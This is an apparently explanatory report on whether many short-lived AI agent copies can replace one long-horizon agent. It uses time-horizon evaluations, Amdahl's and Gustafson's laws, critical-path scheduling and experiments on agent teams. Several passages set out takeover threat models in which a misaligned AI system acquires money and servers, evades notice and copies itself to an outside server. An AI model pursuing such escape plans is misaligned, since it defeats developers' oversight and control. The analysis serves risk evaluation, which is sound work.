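# Sequential dependencies and the limits of running long projects on many AI copies

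## Why the number of copies matters to the risk from long-running AI agents

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can load it onto as many computers as they can pay for. Each running session is called an instance, or copy. Two instances of the same model start with the same abilities, but neither has access to the other's work unless a person or program passes messages between them. An instance acts as an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and responding to the results. For example, it might write some code, run it, read the error message and decide what to try next. Developers already put many instances on one job. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes several such products, including Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to other instances of Claude.

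A long-horizon agent, meaning a single agent that could work coherently on a project for weeks or months, could do much that now takes a human team. Safety researchers worry about such agents. But a developer without a long-horizon agent may still have a large number of short-lived ones, and so may a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. How well many short-lived agents can replace one long-horizon agent depends on the project, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished, and adding copies does not shorten that wait.

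### How evaluators measure the length of a project

The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at a task that takes a person two hours, however long the agent runs. This person is a competent newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day, who would need longer than an employee who already knows the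 code.

Horizons have grown very fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours two years later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons doubled about every seven months. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the headline result that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

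The estimate of a week is uncertain because most of the human times in the new set are themselves estimates, and measurements at the top of the range had become imprecise even before the update. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour figure. The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for error in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

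A larger doubt is whether the estimate holds for other kinds of work, since most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the two companies. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal reports that, in this comparison, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Both sides of the comparison use an 80% success rate, so a stricter reliability standard can't explain the gap. The messiness of real work probably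 explains a good part of it. A week is a reasonable figure for well-specified software tasks with checkable answers, but it is likely much too long for work that depends on judgment.

### Why a long horizon is a warning sign

METR prioritizes horizon measurements that bear on the risks of AI autonomy. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents METR's evaluation of GPT-5 as a way to judge how much risk of catastrophic loss of control a model poses. There are two main reasons to connect the length of an agent's projects with that risk.

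One risk comes from AI research itself. Improving a model takes long projects, and an agent that can carry them out could help build its successor, which could then build the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, years of progress happen within months once agents do the research, and that AI developers have named this a key capability to watch. Anthropic is also concerned that small faults in a model's goals could compound from one generation to the next while people understand them less and less.

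The other reason is that an AI system would need more than an afternoon to escape human control. It would need money, servers that its developer could not switch off, probably some human helpers, and a way to avoid being noticed in the meantime. An agent that loses track of its plan after a few hours therefore seems fairly safe in this respect, however clever it is within those hours.

A short time horizon is reassuring only if the agent works alone. If a thousand agents that each last an hour could do what one agent does in a month or two, a test of a single agent would be the wrong measure of risk for a developer to rely on, because it would understate what the model can do.

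### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, is an early and influential statement of why the number of AI systems matters. Karnofsky argued that AI systems only about as capable as people could still defeat us if they cooperated against us, because there could be so many of them. Much earlier writing about AI takeover had imagined a system far more intelligent than any person.

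Karnofsky starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. He took two figures from an earlier report by Cotra, roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations to train a human-level model and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The same amount of computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated 300 million as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves.

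Karnofsky assumes that each copy can do anything a person working remotely can do, which presumably includes holding down a job for a year. He needed a large number of copies to outweigh humanity, not to make up for copies that lose track of what they are doing. The argument that now concerns evaluators uses the same arithmetic without that assumption. It is that a model that can run once can run a million times, so perhaps many copies can make up for each copy's weakness on long tasks. This is harder to defend, because three hundred million years of labour in a single year is only a total, and it doesn't show how much of that labour anyone can use at once.

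Somebody would have to manage a million AI copies even if each were fully human-level. That means deciding what they will do, writing down their tasks, arranging who reports to whom and settling what happens when two of them change the same thing. This is easy for work like digging ore or watching a city with drones, where the machines need little from each other. It is harder for research and engineering, where workers have to do things in the right order and keep their results consistent. Karnofsky discussed how to coordinate the copies only in a footnote, where he suggested that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other.

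It would be a mistake to rely much on the management problem alone, because some copies could manage others, research may divide more easily than most office work, and companies that adopt AI gradually will have years to learn how to organise it. However, even well-managed copies cannot start a step until the material it depends on exists.

### Three things that copies might do

The claim that many instances "stand in for" one long-horizon agent can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

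The copies might finish the same project sooner than a single instance would. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's figure that running searches in parallel cut the time Claude Research takes on complex questions by up to 90%. A single instance could have done those searches one after another, so the gain is in wall-clock (elapsed) time.

Several AI instances working together might finish a project that no single instance could, because a long project produces more text than one instance can attend to at once. In Claude Research, the team of instances processes 3.75 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent does. Epoch AI counts this among the main attractions of using several instances, because current models would struggle to use that much text in one session.

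Many copies of an agent might also solve a problem that a typical copy can't. If a hundred copies try a hundred approaches, only one has to work, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. METR's data suggest a limit to how much extra attempts help. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts are most useful on the mixed tasks. On tasks where all six runs failed, a thousand more might produce a success, or they might all fail in much the same way.

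Using more copies can speed up a project without making anything new possible, or make a project possible without speeding it up. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which it does not count as a thousand-hour task because anyone could share them out. A thousand copies would finish in an hour, but they would not have shown any ability that one copy lacks. METR's picture of a truly long task is the repair of a complicated system in which each fix exposes new faults that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. A second copy cannot start on a fault that nobody has found, so adding copies may save almost no time. Yet a series of instances might still finish the job, each leaving notes for the next, even if none of them could have lasted to the end. Speed matters to a misaligned system that expects people to discover it soon, while a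 patient developer may only care that the project gets finished.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues in the same essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence that longer projects are easier to divide. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people is nearly impossible, she writes, because each action depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple browser game is hard to split because the pieces keep affecting one another. A month's work splits fairly well, and a project that would take one person years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If that were always true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some planning, others carrying out the pieces, and all keeping records.

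She doubts that it will fully work. People on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that isn't written in the task list, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far better records than any human team does. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. The two were nearly the same for the tasks METR had used up to then, the longest of which took about 20 hours. They may differ greatly for longer projects, and a model's horizon in "solo time" could then rise sharply while its horizon in "team time" rose steadily.

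### Steps that have to wait

A large team can't finish a project immediately, mostly because of sequential dependencies, where one step cannot begin until another has produced its result. Suppose a room needs two coats of paint, each coat takes one painter two hours, and the first must dry for four hours before the second can go on. One painter finishes in eight hours, and four painters finish in five. Forty painters would still need a little over four hours, because adding painters doesn't make the paint dry faster.

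Some steps in AI development cannot start until earlier ones finish. A team that wants a better mixture of training data has to train a model on a candidate mixture and test it, which can take several days, and then use the result to choose what to try next. If each round takes three days and the project needs ten rounds, it will last thirty days whether one instance of a model runs it or ten thousand do. With enough computers, more copies could try many mixtures in each round and might need fewer rounds, but they would still have to wait for the first round's results before using them to choose the second round's mixtures. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit that such indivisible work places on the gain from extra workers. A faster agent also shortens the steps that cannot be divided among agents, and METR reports that agents typically work several times faster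 than people on the tasks they complete.

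## Amdahl's law: how the indivisible part of a project caps the speedup

A painter who takes eight hours to give a room two coats spends half that time waiting for paint to dry, so no crew, however large, could finish the room twice as fast. Amdahl's law is the general form of this arithmetic. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who made the argument at a conference in 1967.

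Some engineers had long predicted that the next large gains in computing would come from connecting many machines to work on one problem. Amdahl (1967) argued that a single faster machine was usually the better investment. About 40% of the instructions that computers ran in ordinary use were for what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential by nature. He thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. If housekeeping takes a fifth of a program's running time, a computer that did everything else instantly would run the program five times as fast. If it takes a little over an eighth, the limit is about seven times. Amdahl therefore estimated that parallel machines could run a program at most five to seven times as fast.

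### The formula and its ceiling

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but his argument leads to one in a few steps. Let the time that one worker needs for the whole project be 1, and let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time that nobody can divide among workers. The serial part takes s, however many workers there are. The rest would take one worker 1 − s, so N workers who share it equally need (1 − s)/N. The team's total time is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the single worker's time divided by that sum:

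speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. Painting the room has a serial fraction of 50%, so its speedup stays below 2. With four painters the formula gives 1.6, which matches the drop from eight hours to five.

Suppose a project would take one AI agent 100 weeks and 5% of it is serial. A hundred agents would finish in 5.95 weeks, which is 16.8 times as fast. Ten thousand agents would finish in 5.01 weeks, or 19.96 times as fast. The additional 9,900 agents save less than a week. Adding more agents can never bring the speedup to 20, because the serial work alone takes 5 weeks.

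| Serial fraction | 10 workers | 100 workers | 10,000 workers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.96 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |

(The entries of 2.00 and 5.00 are rounded up from slightly less.)

Most of the gain comes early. Nineteen workers are enough to do the 5% project ten times as fast, which is half the ceiling. A project with serial fraction s needs (1 − s)/s workers to get halfway. Beyond that point, reducing the serial part usually helps more than adding workers. With 100 workers, cutting the serial fraction from 5% to 1% triples the speedup, while adding 9,900 workers raises it by less than a fifth.

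Amdahl drew a related conclusion about hardware, that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. The same applies to AI agents. If each agent does every step five times as fast as a person, a large team could finish the project that is 5% sequential up to 100 times as fast as one person. The extra factor of five doesn't apply to time the agents spend waiting for other things, such as a training run or drying paint.

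Amdahl also thought that real machines would do worse than the housekeeping argument alone implied. Physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven materials, and he estimated that these would cut a parallel machine's performance by a factor of roughly three to ten compared with a tidy version of the same problem. He estimated that even two processors sharing one memory would need 2.2 times the hardware to deliver 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes interfere with each other. The formula omits these losses because it assumes that a team shares its work perfectly and never has to coordinate.

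### Gustafson's reply

By the 1980s, Amdahl's law was the main reason to doubt that machines with very many processors would be worth building. At Sandia National Laboratories, John Gustafson and his colleagues ran programs with serial fractions between 0.4 and 0.8% on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200 for such programs. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,021 for a simulation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow.

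The Sandia researchers got these results by making the problems bigger. Gustafson argued that scientists who get a more powerful computer seldom use it to solve the same problem faster. Instead, they choose a finer grid or a more detailed model and let it run for about as long as before. Processors can share most of the added work, while loading the program and reading in the data take about the same time as before. He concluded that it was more realistic to assume a fixed running time than a fixed problem size.

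The formula for this case, which Gustafson credits to his colleague E. Barsis, starts from the team's time instead of the single worker's. Let the team's time be 1, of which s goes on serial work and 1 − s on work that all N workers share. A lone worker would need the same s for the serial part and N times as long for the rest:

scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

With s at 5% and 100 workers this comes to about 95, and with 10,000 workers to about 9,500. There is no ceiling.

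Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas agree, but they define s differently. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time one worker would take, while Gustafson's is the serial share of the time the team takes. The enlarged project would occupy a lone worker for 95.05 units of time, of which only 0.05 are serial. That is a serial fraction of about 0.05% in Amdahl's sense, and putting it into his formula with 100 workers again gives a speedup of about 95. The two men disagree about what people do with extra workers, which depends on what those people want.

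### Fixed goals and open-ended goals

Amdahl's law fits a goal that stays the same regardless of the number of workers, such as proving a particular theorem or porting a particular program to another language. It also fits METR's example of a complicated system in which each repair exposes the next fault, since adding workers doesn't make the system bigger. Gustafson's law fits a goal of doing as much as possible in a fixed time. If a company wants agents to look for security flaws in as many programs as they can before a deadline, a hundred agents may search nearly a hundred times as many programs as one agent.

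Commercial software development is somewhere in between. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, predicts that people will mostly use coding agents to take on more work, as the Sandia scientists did with their processors. It also predicts that companies will keep adding agents until the human engineers who coordinate them become the bottleneck. The second prediction depends on agents remaining poor at coordinating one another, and they may improve.

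A misaligned AI system could have both fixed goals and goals that scale with the number of copies. If it needs one working copy of itself on an outside server before its developer closes a security hole, the goal is fixed, and Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed it up. If it wants to earn money from many small online jobs, each copy can take a different job, and total earnings grow with the number of copies until the jobs run out. A plan that needs both the server and the money has to wait for whichever takes longer.

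Gustafson's speedup is easy to misuse in forecasts because it measures the amount of work a team does, and the value of that work may grow much more slowly. A hundred agents that each run a variant of the same experiment do a hundred times the work of one agent but probably don't learn a hundred times as much. The law also assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the project grows. This was roughly true of loading a program at Sandia, but it is less likely to hold for research, where a more ambitious aim often requires more rounds of experiments done in sequence. Amdahl's law is the better guide for a developer who wants a model with one specific new ability rather than the best model available by the end of the year.

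### A direct test on teams of AI agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely teams of AI agents follow Amdahl's law. It came out as a preprint in March 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. The published abstract states the laws more firmly than the preprint did, according to Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks new research.

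Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. A team had to write twenty short Python functions, each in its own file and each with a detailed specification and ready-made tests. There were three such jobs, a library of mathematical utilities, a set of tools for analysing sales data and a library for drawing vector graphics. The researchers gave each job three versions with different dependencies:

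- In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain and the other eighteen were independent.
- In the mixed version, ten formed a chain and ten were independent.
- In the highly serial version, sixteen formed a chain and four were independent.

In the mathematics library, for example, the variance function called the mean function, which called the function for summing a list. If the serial fraction is taken to be the share of the twenty functions that were in such a chain, Amdahl's formula gives five agents a maximum speedup of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 on the three versions.

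The agents worked in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent received a list of which functions were finished and who owned the rest. All the agents then replied at the same time, by writing code, running tests or sending messages. The researchers ran each combination five times. In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before work began, giving each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents had to decide among themselves who did what.

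When functions were assigned in advance, teams sped up most on the highly parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones, and hardly at all on the highly serial ones, which is the order Amdahl's law predicts. On the highly parallel jobs, their speedup was 2.19 (apparently the median), still significantly below the law's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 taken alone was not significantly below the limit.

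This is weaker support for the law than it appears. Amdahl's formula assumes that everyone else is idle during the serial part, but in these jobs the other agents could write independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. If every function took equally long, five agents could have finished the highly parallel job five times as fast as one agent, well above the formula's limit of 3.6. They could have finished the mixed job twice as fast, while the formula allows only 1.7 times. The teams were therefore further from the best possible schedule than the comparison with the formula suggests. The experiment does support the broader claim that extra agents help less when the chains of dependent steps are longer.

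### What went wrong when the agents organised themselves

Across all runs, the median speedup was 1.36 when a program assigned the functions and 0.88 when the agents chose for themselves. A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. The pre-assigned teams did better with each of the three models.

Problems recorded in the logs explain much of the difference. Agents tried to edit the same file at once, overwrote teammates' files, and started functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same first function, which rounds numbers for a drawing. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for pre-assigned teams. The self-organised teams also exchanged many more messages and spent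 more rounds talking without completing anything.

Letting agents choose their own work did reduce the time spent waiting for slow teammates. Each round lasts until the slowest agent has replied. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds in pre-assigned teams and 1.42 seconds in self-organised ones, where a faster agent could pick up unfinished functions. Among pre-assigned teams, the gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on parallel ones. The time saved by self-organising was far too small to make up for the confusion.

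Teams also cost more to run because they use more tokens. On the highly serial jobs, pre-assigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, for a speedup of 1.13. Agents without work kept replying in every round, and each reply used tokens. In one mixed job, 45% of a Gemini team's replies achieved nothing, and many of them congratulated the agent that was still working. A Claude agent on another team reported in thirteen consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. Software that woke agents only when they had something to do could prevent some of this. Among self-organised teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speed did not.

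Two details of the method probably make the self-organised teams look better than they were. When a team failed to finish within the round limit, Mieczkowski and colleagues reran the trial up to twice and excluded teams that never finished. Only self-organised teams needed retries: 60 with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and 5 with Gemini. The agents also declared functions finished themselves, with no separate check that the tests passed, so some fast runs may have ended with faulty code.

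### From five agents to thousands

Five agents are too few to measure the serial fractions that matter for very large teams. Amdahl's formula gives five agents a speedup of 4.8 on a project that is 1% serial and 5 on a project with no serial part. Ordinary variation between runs would hide that difference. With 10,000 agents, the same two projects have speedups of 99 and 10,000. An experiment with small teams could therefore find a speedup nearly proportional to team size without showing whether a large team's speedup would level off near 100 or keep growing.

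An agent can write one short function so quickly that a few messages can take as long as the function. If each piece of a project took a day, the same messages would take up a small share of the time, so the figure of 0.88 may be too pessimistic for large projects. Newer models may also organise themselves better than these three did. On the other hand, coordination takes more work as a team grows, which is the subject of Brooks's law, and five agents are too few to show much of this effect.

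Most importantly, the researchers had already done the planning. They chose the twenty functions, wrote the specifications and set the dependencies, and the system told every agent what was finished. On an open project, somebody has to work out what the pieces are, often by trying an approach and finding that it fails. That planning may itself be serial, and the test didn't measure how long it takes because the agents started after it was done. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave dependencies that teams must discover for themselves as a question for later work.

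### Where the law is a poor model of projects

Amdahl's law takes the serial fraction as given. This is reasonable for a computer program, because an engineer can run it and time its parts, but nobody can time the parts of a project before it is done. If each repair to a system may expose another fault, for example, the number of sequential repairs becomes clear only at the end. For large teams, even a small error in the estimated serial fraction can greatly change the predicted speedup. With 10,000 workers, a serial fraction of 1% gives a speedup of 99, while 0.1% gives 909.

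The serial fraction also changes when people reorganise the work. Two programmers who agree at the start on the format of the messages between an app and its server can build both at once, when one might otherwise have waited for the other. Amdahl doubted that even a dedicated machine could get the housekeeping share down to about 13%, yet twenty years later the serial fraction of the Sandia programs was below 1%. Those were large simulations and may have been unusually easy to divide, so he may still have been right about the typical program of 1967. But a confident estimate of how serial a kind of work must be can be badly wrong for part of that work, and current guesses about AI research could be wrong in the same way.

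The formula also assumes that every part of a project either must be done by a single worker or can be shared among any number without loss. Much real work fits neither description. Thirty writers can take one chapter each of a thirty-chapter manual, but three thousand writers cannot make it a hundred times faster again, so the formula overestimates the speedup for work like this. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents with an extra term for how efficiently a system coordinates them, and describes this version as a back-of-envelope aid that still needs testing. The extra term can lower the predicted speedup to a more realistic level, but nobody yet knows what its value would be for a thousand agents.

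In other cases the formula underestimates the speedup, because steps that cannot be divided can still overlap with other work. Suppose the painter has two rooms to paint, and each needs two coats that take two hours apiece, with four hours of drying between them. Painting one room after the other takes sixteen hours. If the painter puts the first coat on the second room while the first room dries, both are finished in ten. Drying still takes up half of each room's eight hours, and extra painters cannot shorten it. To work out how soon the job can end, a planner has to know which steps must wait for which others, and a single serial fraction doesn't include that information.

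## Critical paths: how the longest chain of dependent steps sets the shortest possible schedule

A planner can calculate a project's earliest possible finish from how long each step takes and which other steps it has to wait for. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) described what became the standard way to do this, the critical path method. Kelley worked with the computer maker Remington Rand, and Walker represented the chemical company DuPont, which wanted a computer to help schedule the building and repair of its plants. Planners had usually decided the order of the steps and their dates at the same time. Kelley and Walker had them set the order first, then calculate the dates from that order and the length of each step.

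### A project drawn as a graph

Kelley and Walker drew each step as an arrow and joined the arrows where one step has to wait for another. Many planners now draw the steps as boxes and use arrows for the dependencies. Both drawings are dependency graphs. To build one, the planner asks, for each step, what comes immediately before and after it and what can go on at the same time. Arrows can't lead back to an earlier step, and each step has to be completely finished before any step that depends on it starts.

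Suppose a team of AI agents has to replace an old booking system with a new server and a phone app. The project has seven steps, and only one agent can work on each.

| Step | Days | Waits for | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write the specification | 2 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Build the server | 6 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C. Design the screens | 3 | A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
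| D. Write the test cases | 4 | A | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| E. Check the test cases | 2 | D | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| F. Build the app | 5 | B and C | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| G. Test everything | 2 | E and F | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The planner works forwards from day 0 to find the earliest start for each step. A step can start once every step it depends on has finished. The screen designs are ready by day 5 but the server only by day 8, so work on the app starts on day 8. It ends on day 13, the final test takes two more days, and the project ends on day 15.

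To find each step's latest start, the planner works backwards from day 15. The final test must start by day 13, so work on the app must start by day 8 and the screen designs by day 5. A step's slack is the difference between its latest and earliest start, which is how long it can slip without delaying the project. Writing and checking the test cases share five days of slack, so if the agent writing them starts five days late, the agent checking them has none left.

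The steps without slack (A, B, F and G) form the critical path. They take 15 days in total, and a delay to any of them delays the whole project. One agent would need 24 days to do all seven steps. Because one agent can follow the critical path while another does C, D and E, two agents need only 15 days, and a third would not shorten the schedule.

### How much a given number of workers can help

We can set a minimum schedule for a project with thousands of steps using only the total time of all the steps, W, and the length of the critical path, C. N equal workers together do only N days of work per day, so they need at least W/N days. They also need at least C days, so the shortest possible schedule is at least as long as the larger of W/N and C.

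If no worker is ever idle while a step is ready to start, the schedule also has an upper limit of (W − C)/N + C. Computer scientists usually credit this result to Ronald Graham and Richard Brent. Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, describe the rule for a computer with several processors, where each processor that becomes free takes the first task on a list that is ready to start.

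If a worker is idle, every step that can run is already running, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. That chain therefore gets a day shorter each day a worker is idle, so there can be at most C such days. If there are C of them, at least one worker is busy on each, which leaves at most W − C days of work for the days when all N are busy.

Suppose a project has 1,000 agent-days of work and a critical path of 40 days.

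| Agents | Shortest conceivable schedule (days) | Longest schedule under the rule (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 136 |
| 25 | 40 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 40 | 49.6 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 41.0 |

With 25 agents, the project could take 40 days or nearly twice that, depending on how well the other work fits around the longest chain. With 1,000 agents, the order of the work hardly matters. The figures in the last column also match Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 4%, because the formula assumes no other work happens while the chain runs.

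The rule guarantees a maximum time, but adding a worker can still delay the project. Suppose a list has nine tasks, in this order: one that takes three days, three that take two days each, four that take four days each and one that takes nine days. The nine-day task has to wait for the three-day task, and the four-day tasks have to wait for the last of the two-day tasks. Three workers finish in 12 days. With a fourth worker, the four-day tasks become available sooner and occupy everyone, so the nine-day task starts on day 6 instead of day 3 and the project takes 15 days. Moving the nine-day task up the list prevents this delay, which is a good reason to prioritize steps on the critical path.

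For an evaluator estimating how soon a very large number of copies could finish a dangerous project, C matters much more than the number of copies. Like Amdahl's formula, these limits leave out the time spent on coordination, so real teams will usually take longer.

### Shortening the path

A manager can pay to speed up a step, for example by adding people or better equipment. Kelley and Walker gave every step a normal duration, at which it is cheapest, and a crash duration, the shortest possible at any reasonable price. They usually assumed that the cost rises in a straight line between the two. Their program started with every step at its normal duration, then shortened whichever critical steps were cheapest to speed up. As the project became shorter, more steps became critical, and the program had to change which ones it shortened.

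In the booking system, for example, cutting the server work from six days to three shortens the project from 15 days to 12 and makes the chain through the screen designs critical as well. Cutting the server work to two days would save no more time unless the screen designs also took a day less. To shorten the project further, the manager has to speed up a step in each chain or a step that both share, such as building the app.

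DuPont tried the method on plans for a $10 million chemical plant with 393 construction jobs. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. The computer's schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and a 1% increase in direct costs would cut another two months. But DuPont did not run the project from this schedule, and Kelley and Walker thought the first two months might only reflect padding or errors in the official estimate. The test gave better evidence that people are bad at guessing where the critical path lies. Of 156 deliveries and design approvals, seven were critical, and the normal planning group had missed three of them.

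The evidence from DuPont's works in Louisville is stronger because the staff there used the method. They cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mostly through better analysis, and Kelley and Walker expected faster work on the critical jobs to bring it down to 78. The result comes from one plant, and the method's inventors reported it, but shutdowns happen many times a year, so the comparison is probably fair.

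Sometimes it is easier to change which steps depend on each other than to speed up any of them. Suppose the agents spend an extra day on the specification to settle the exact format of the messages between the server and the app. They can then build the app without waiting for the server, and the longest chain becomes the specification, the screen designs, the app and the final test, which take 13 days. The team needs a third agent to meet this schedule, so the change to the plan has made an extra agent useful. However, if the message format turns out to be wrong, the agents will have to change both the server and the app.

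*APWA* (Rose, Laws and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of redesign. A manager agent divides a large task into pieces that need no communication with each other, hands them to workers that can number in the thousands, and then plans again. This suits jobs like extracting facts from many documents, but each new plan still has to wait for the previous round's results.

### Waiting for the slowest branch

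So far every step has had a known duration. Real durations vary, and when many branches of a project must all finish before the next step can start, the variation makes the project longer even if no branch is slower on average.

Suppose a step normally takes four days but has a one-in-ten chance of taking ten, so that it averages 4.6 days. If ten such steps run side by side and the next step needs all ten results, the chance that all ten finish in four days is only 35%, and the average wait is 7.9 days. With fifty steps the average wait is almost ten days, though a plan based on the average duration of each step would still allow only 4.6.

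The US Navy was using a similar method, PERT, for its Polaris missile programme. Kelley and Walker objected that PERT put average durations into the calculation, which made every predicted date too early. They suggested carrying the whole range of possible durations through the calculation instead.

The example assumes that the delays are independent. If all ten steps rely on one overloaded server, they tend to be late together, and the average wait falls back towards 4.6 days. If the next step doesn't need all the results, managers can also shorten the wait by letting it begin with those that have arrived.

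AI agents don't always do this. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies three coding products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, in which a main agent decides during the work whether to launch helpers called sub-agents. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, gave 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. Two had reported back by minute 27. The main agent assumed that sub-agents had two hours, so it waited for the whole batch, and the other 18 were still running at the deadline. It never combined or tested the pieces, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The division of labour was sensible, but waiting for the whole batch meant that a single unfinished sub-agent could hold up the combining and testing.

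### Dependencies that nobody knows in advance

The critical path method needs a complete graph of jobs and their dependencies before work begins. DuPont's maintenance staff doubted that they could provide one, because nobody knows exactly what a chemical reactor needs until someone opens it. But most jobs came up in every shutdown, and most of the others were at least 90% certain to come up in any particular shutdown. Few jobs were on the critical path, so the slack in the others could absorb most surprises, and fewer than twelve prepared schedules usually covered the typical situations. Even when about 40% of the plan for the new chemical plant changed, revising the schedule took only a tenth of the original effort.

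Research and debugging are harder to plan because each project is partly new. If a program has ten faults, each hidden until the one before it is repaired, and each takes three days to find and repair, the critical path is 30 days long. But a planner may learn of the tenth fault only after 27 days. Someone who knew about all ten from the start might have repaired them at the same time. Much of the critical path therefore consists of finding things out, and extra agents help only if they can investigate several possibilities at once and so find some later faults early.

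A related problem is rework, where a result forces the team to redo an earlier step. The graph then has a loop, and the length of its longest chain depends on how many times the team repeats those steps. Suppose each final test of the booking system has a one-in-three chance of revealing a fault so serious that the agents have to rebuild the server, then the app, and test again. Each repeat takes 13 days, and the project needs half a repeat on average, so its expected length rises from 15 days to 21.5. Testing a rough version of the server early might help a great deal, but adding agents would not, since all three steps are on the critical path.

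A large team can also increase the amount of rework. If fifty agents have built on the server's design before someone finds the fault, all fifty may have to change what they built. This is a reason to settle the riskiest questions before expanding the team, even though most of the available agents sit idle in the meantime.

However, investigating before building can take too long, as another run in the study by Li and colleagues shows. Kimi Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files, and launched 17 sub-agents to study how the original behaved but none to write the replacement. The main agent waited for their reports and was still planning the code when the run ended, so the result passed none of the 785 tests. Li and colleagues call this pseudo-concurrency, meaning that many agents are active but the steps that determine when the project ends still happen one after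 another.

### How developers measure the critical path of agent teams

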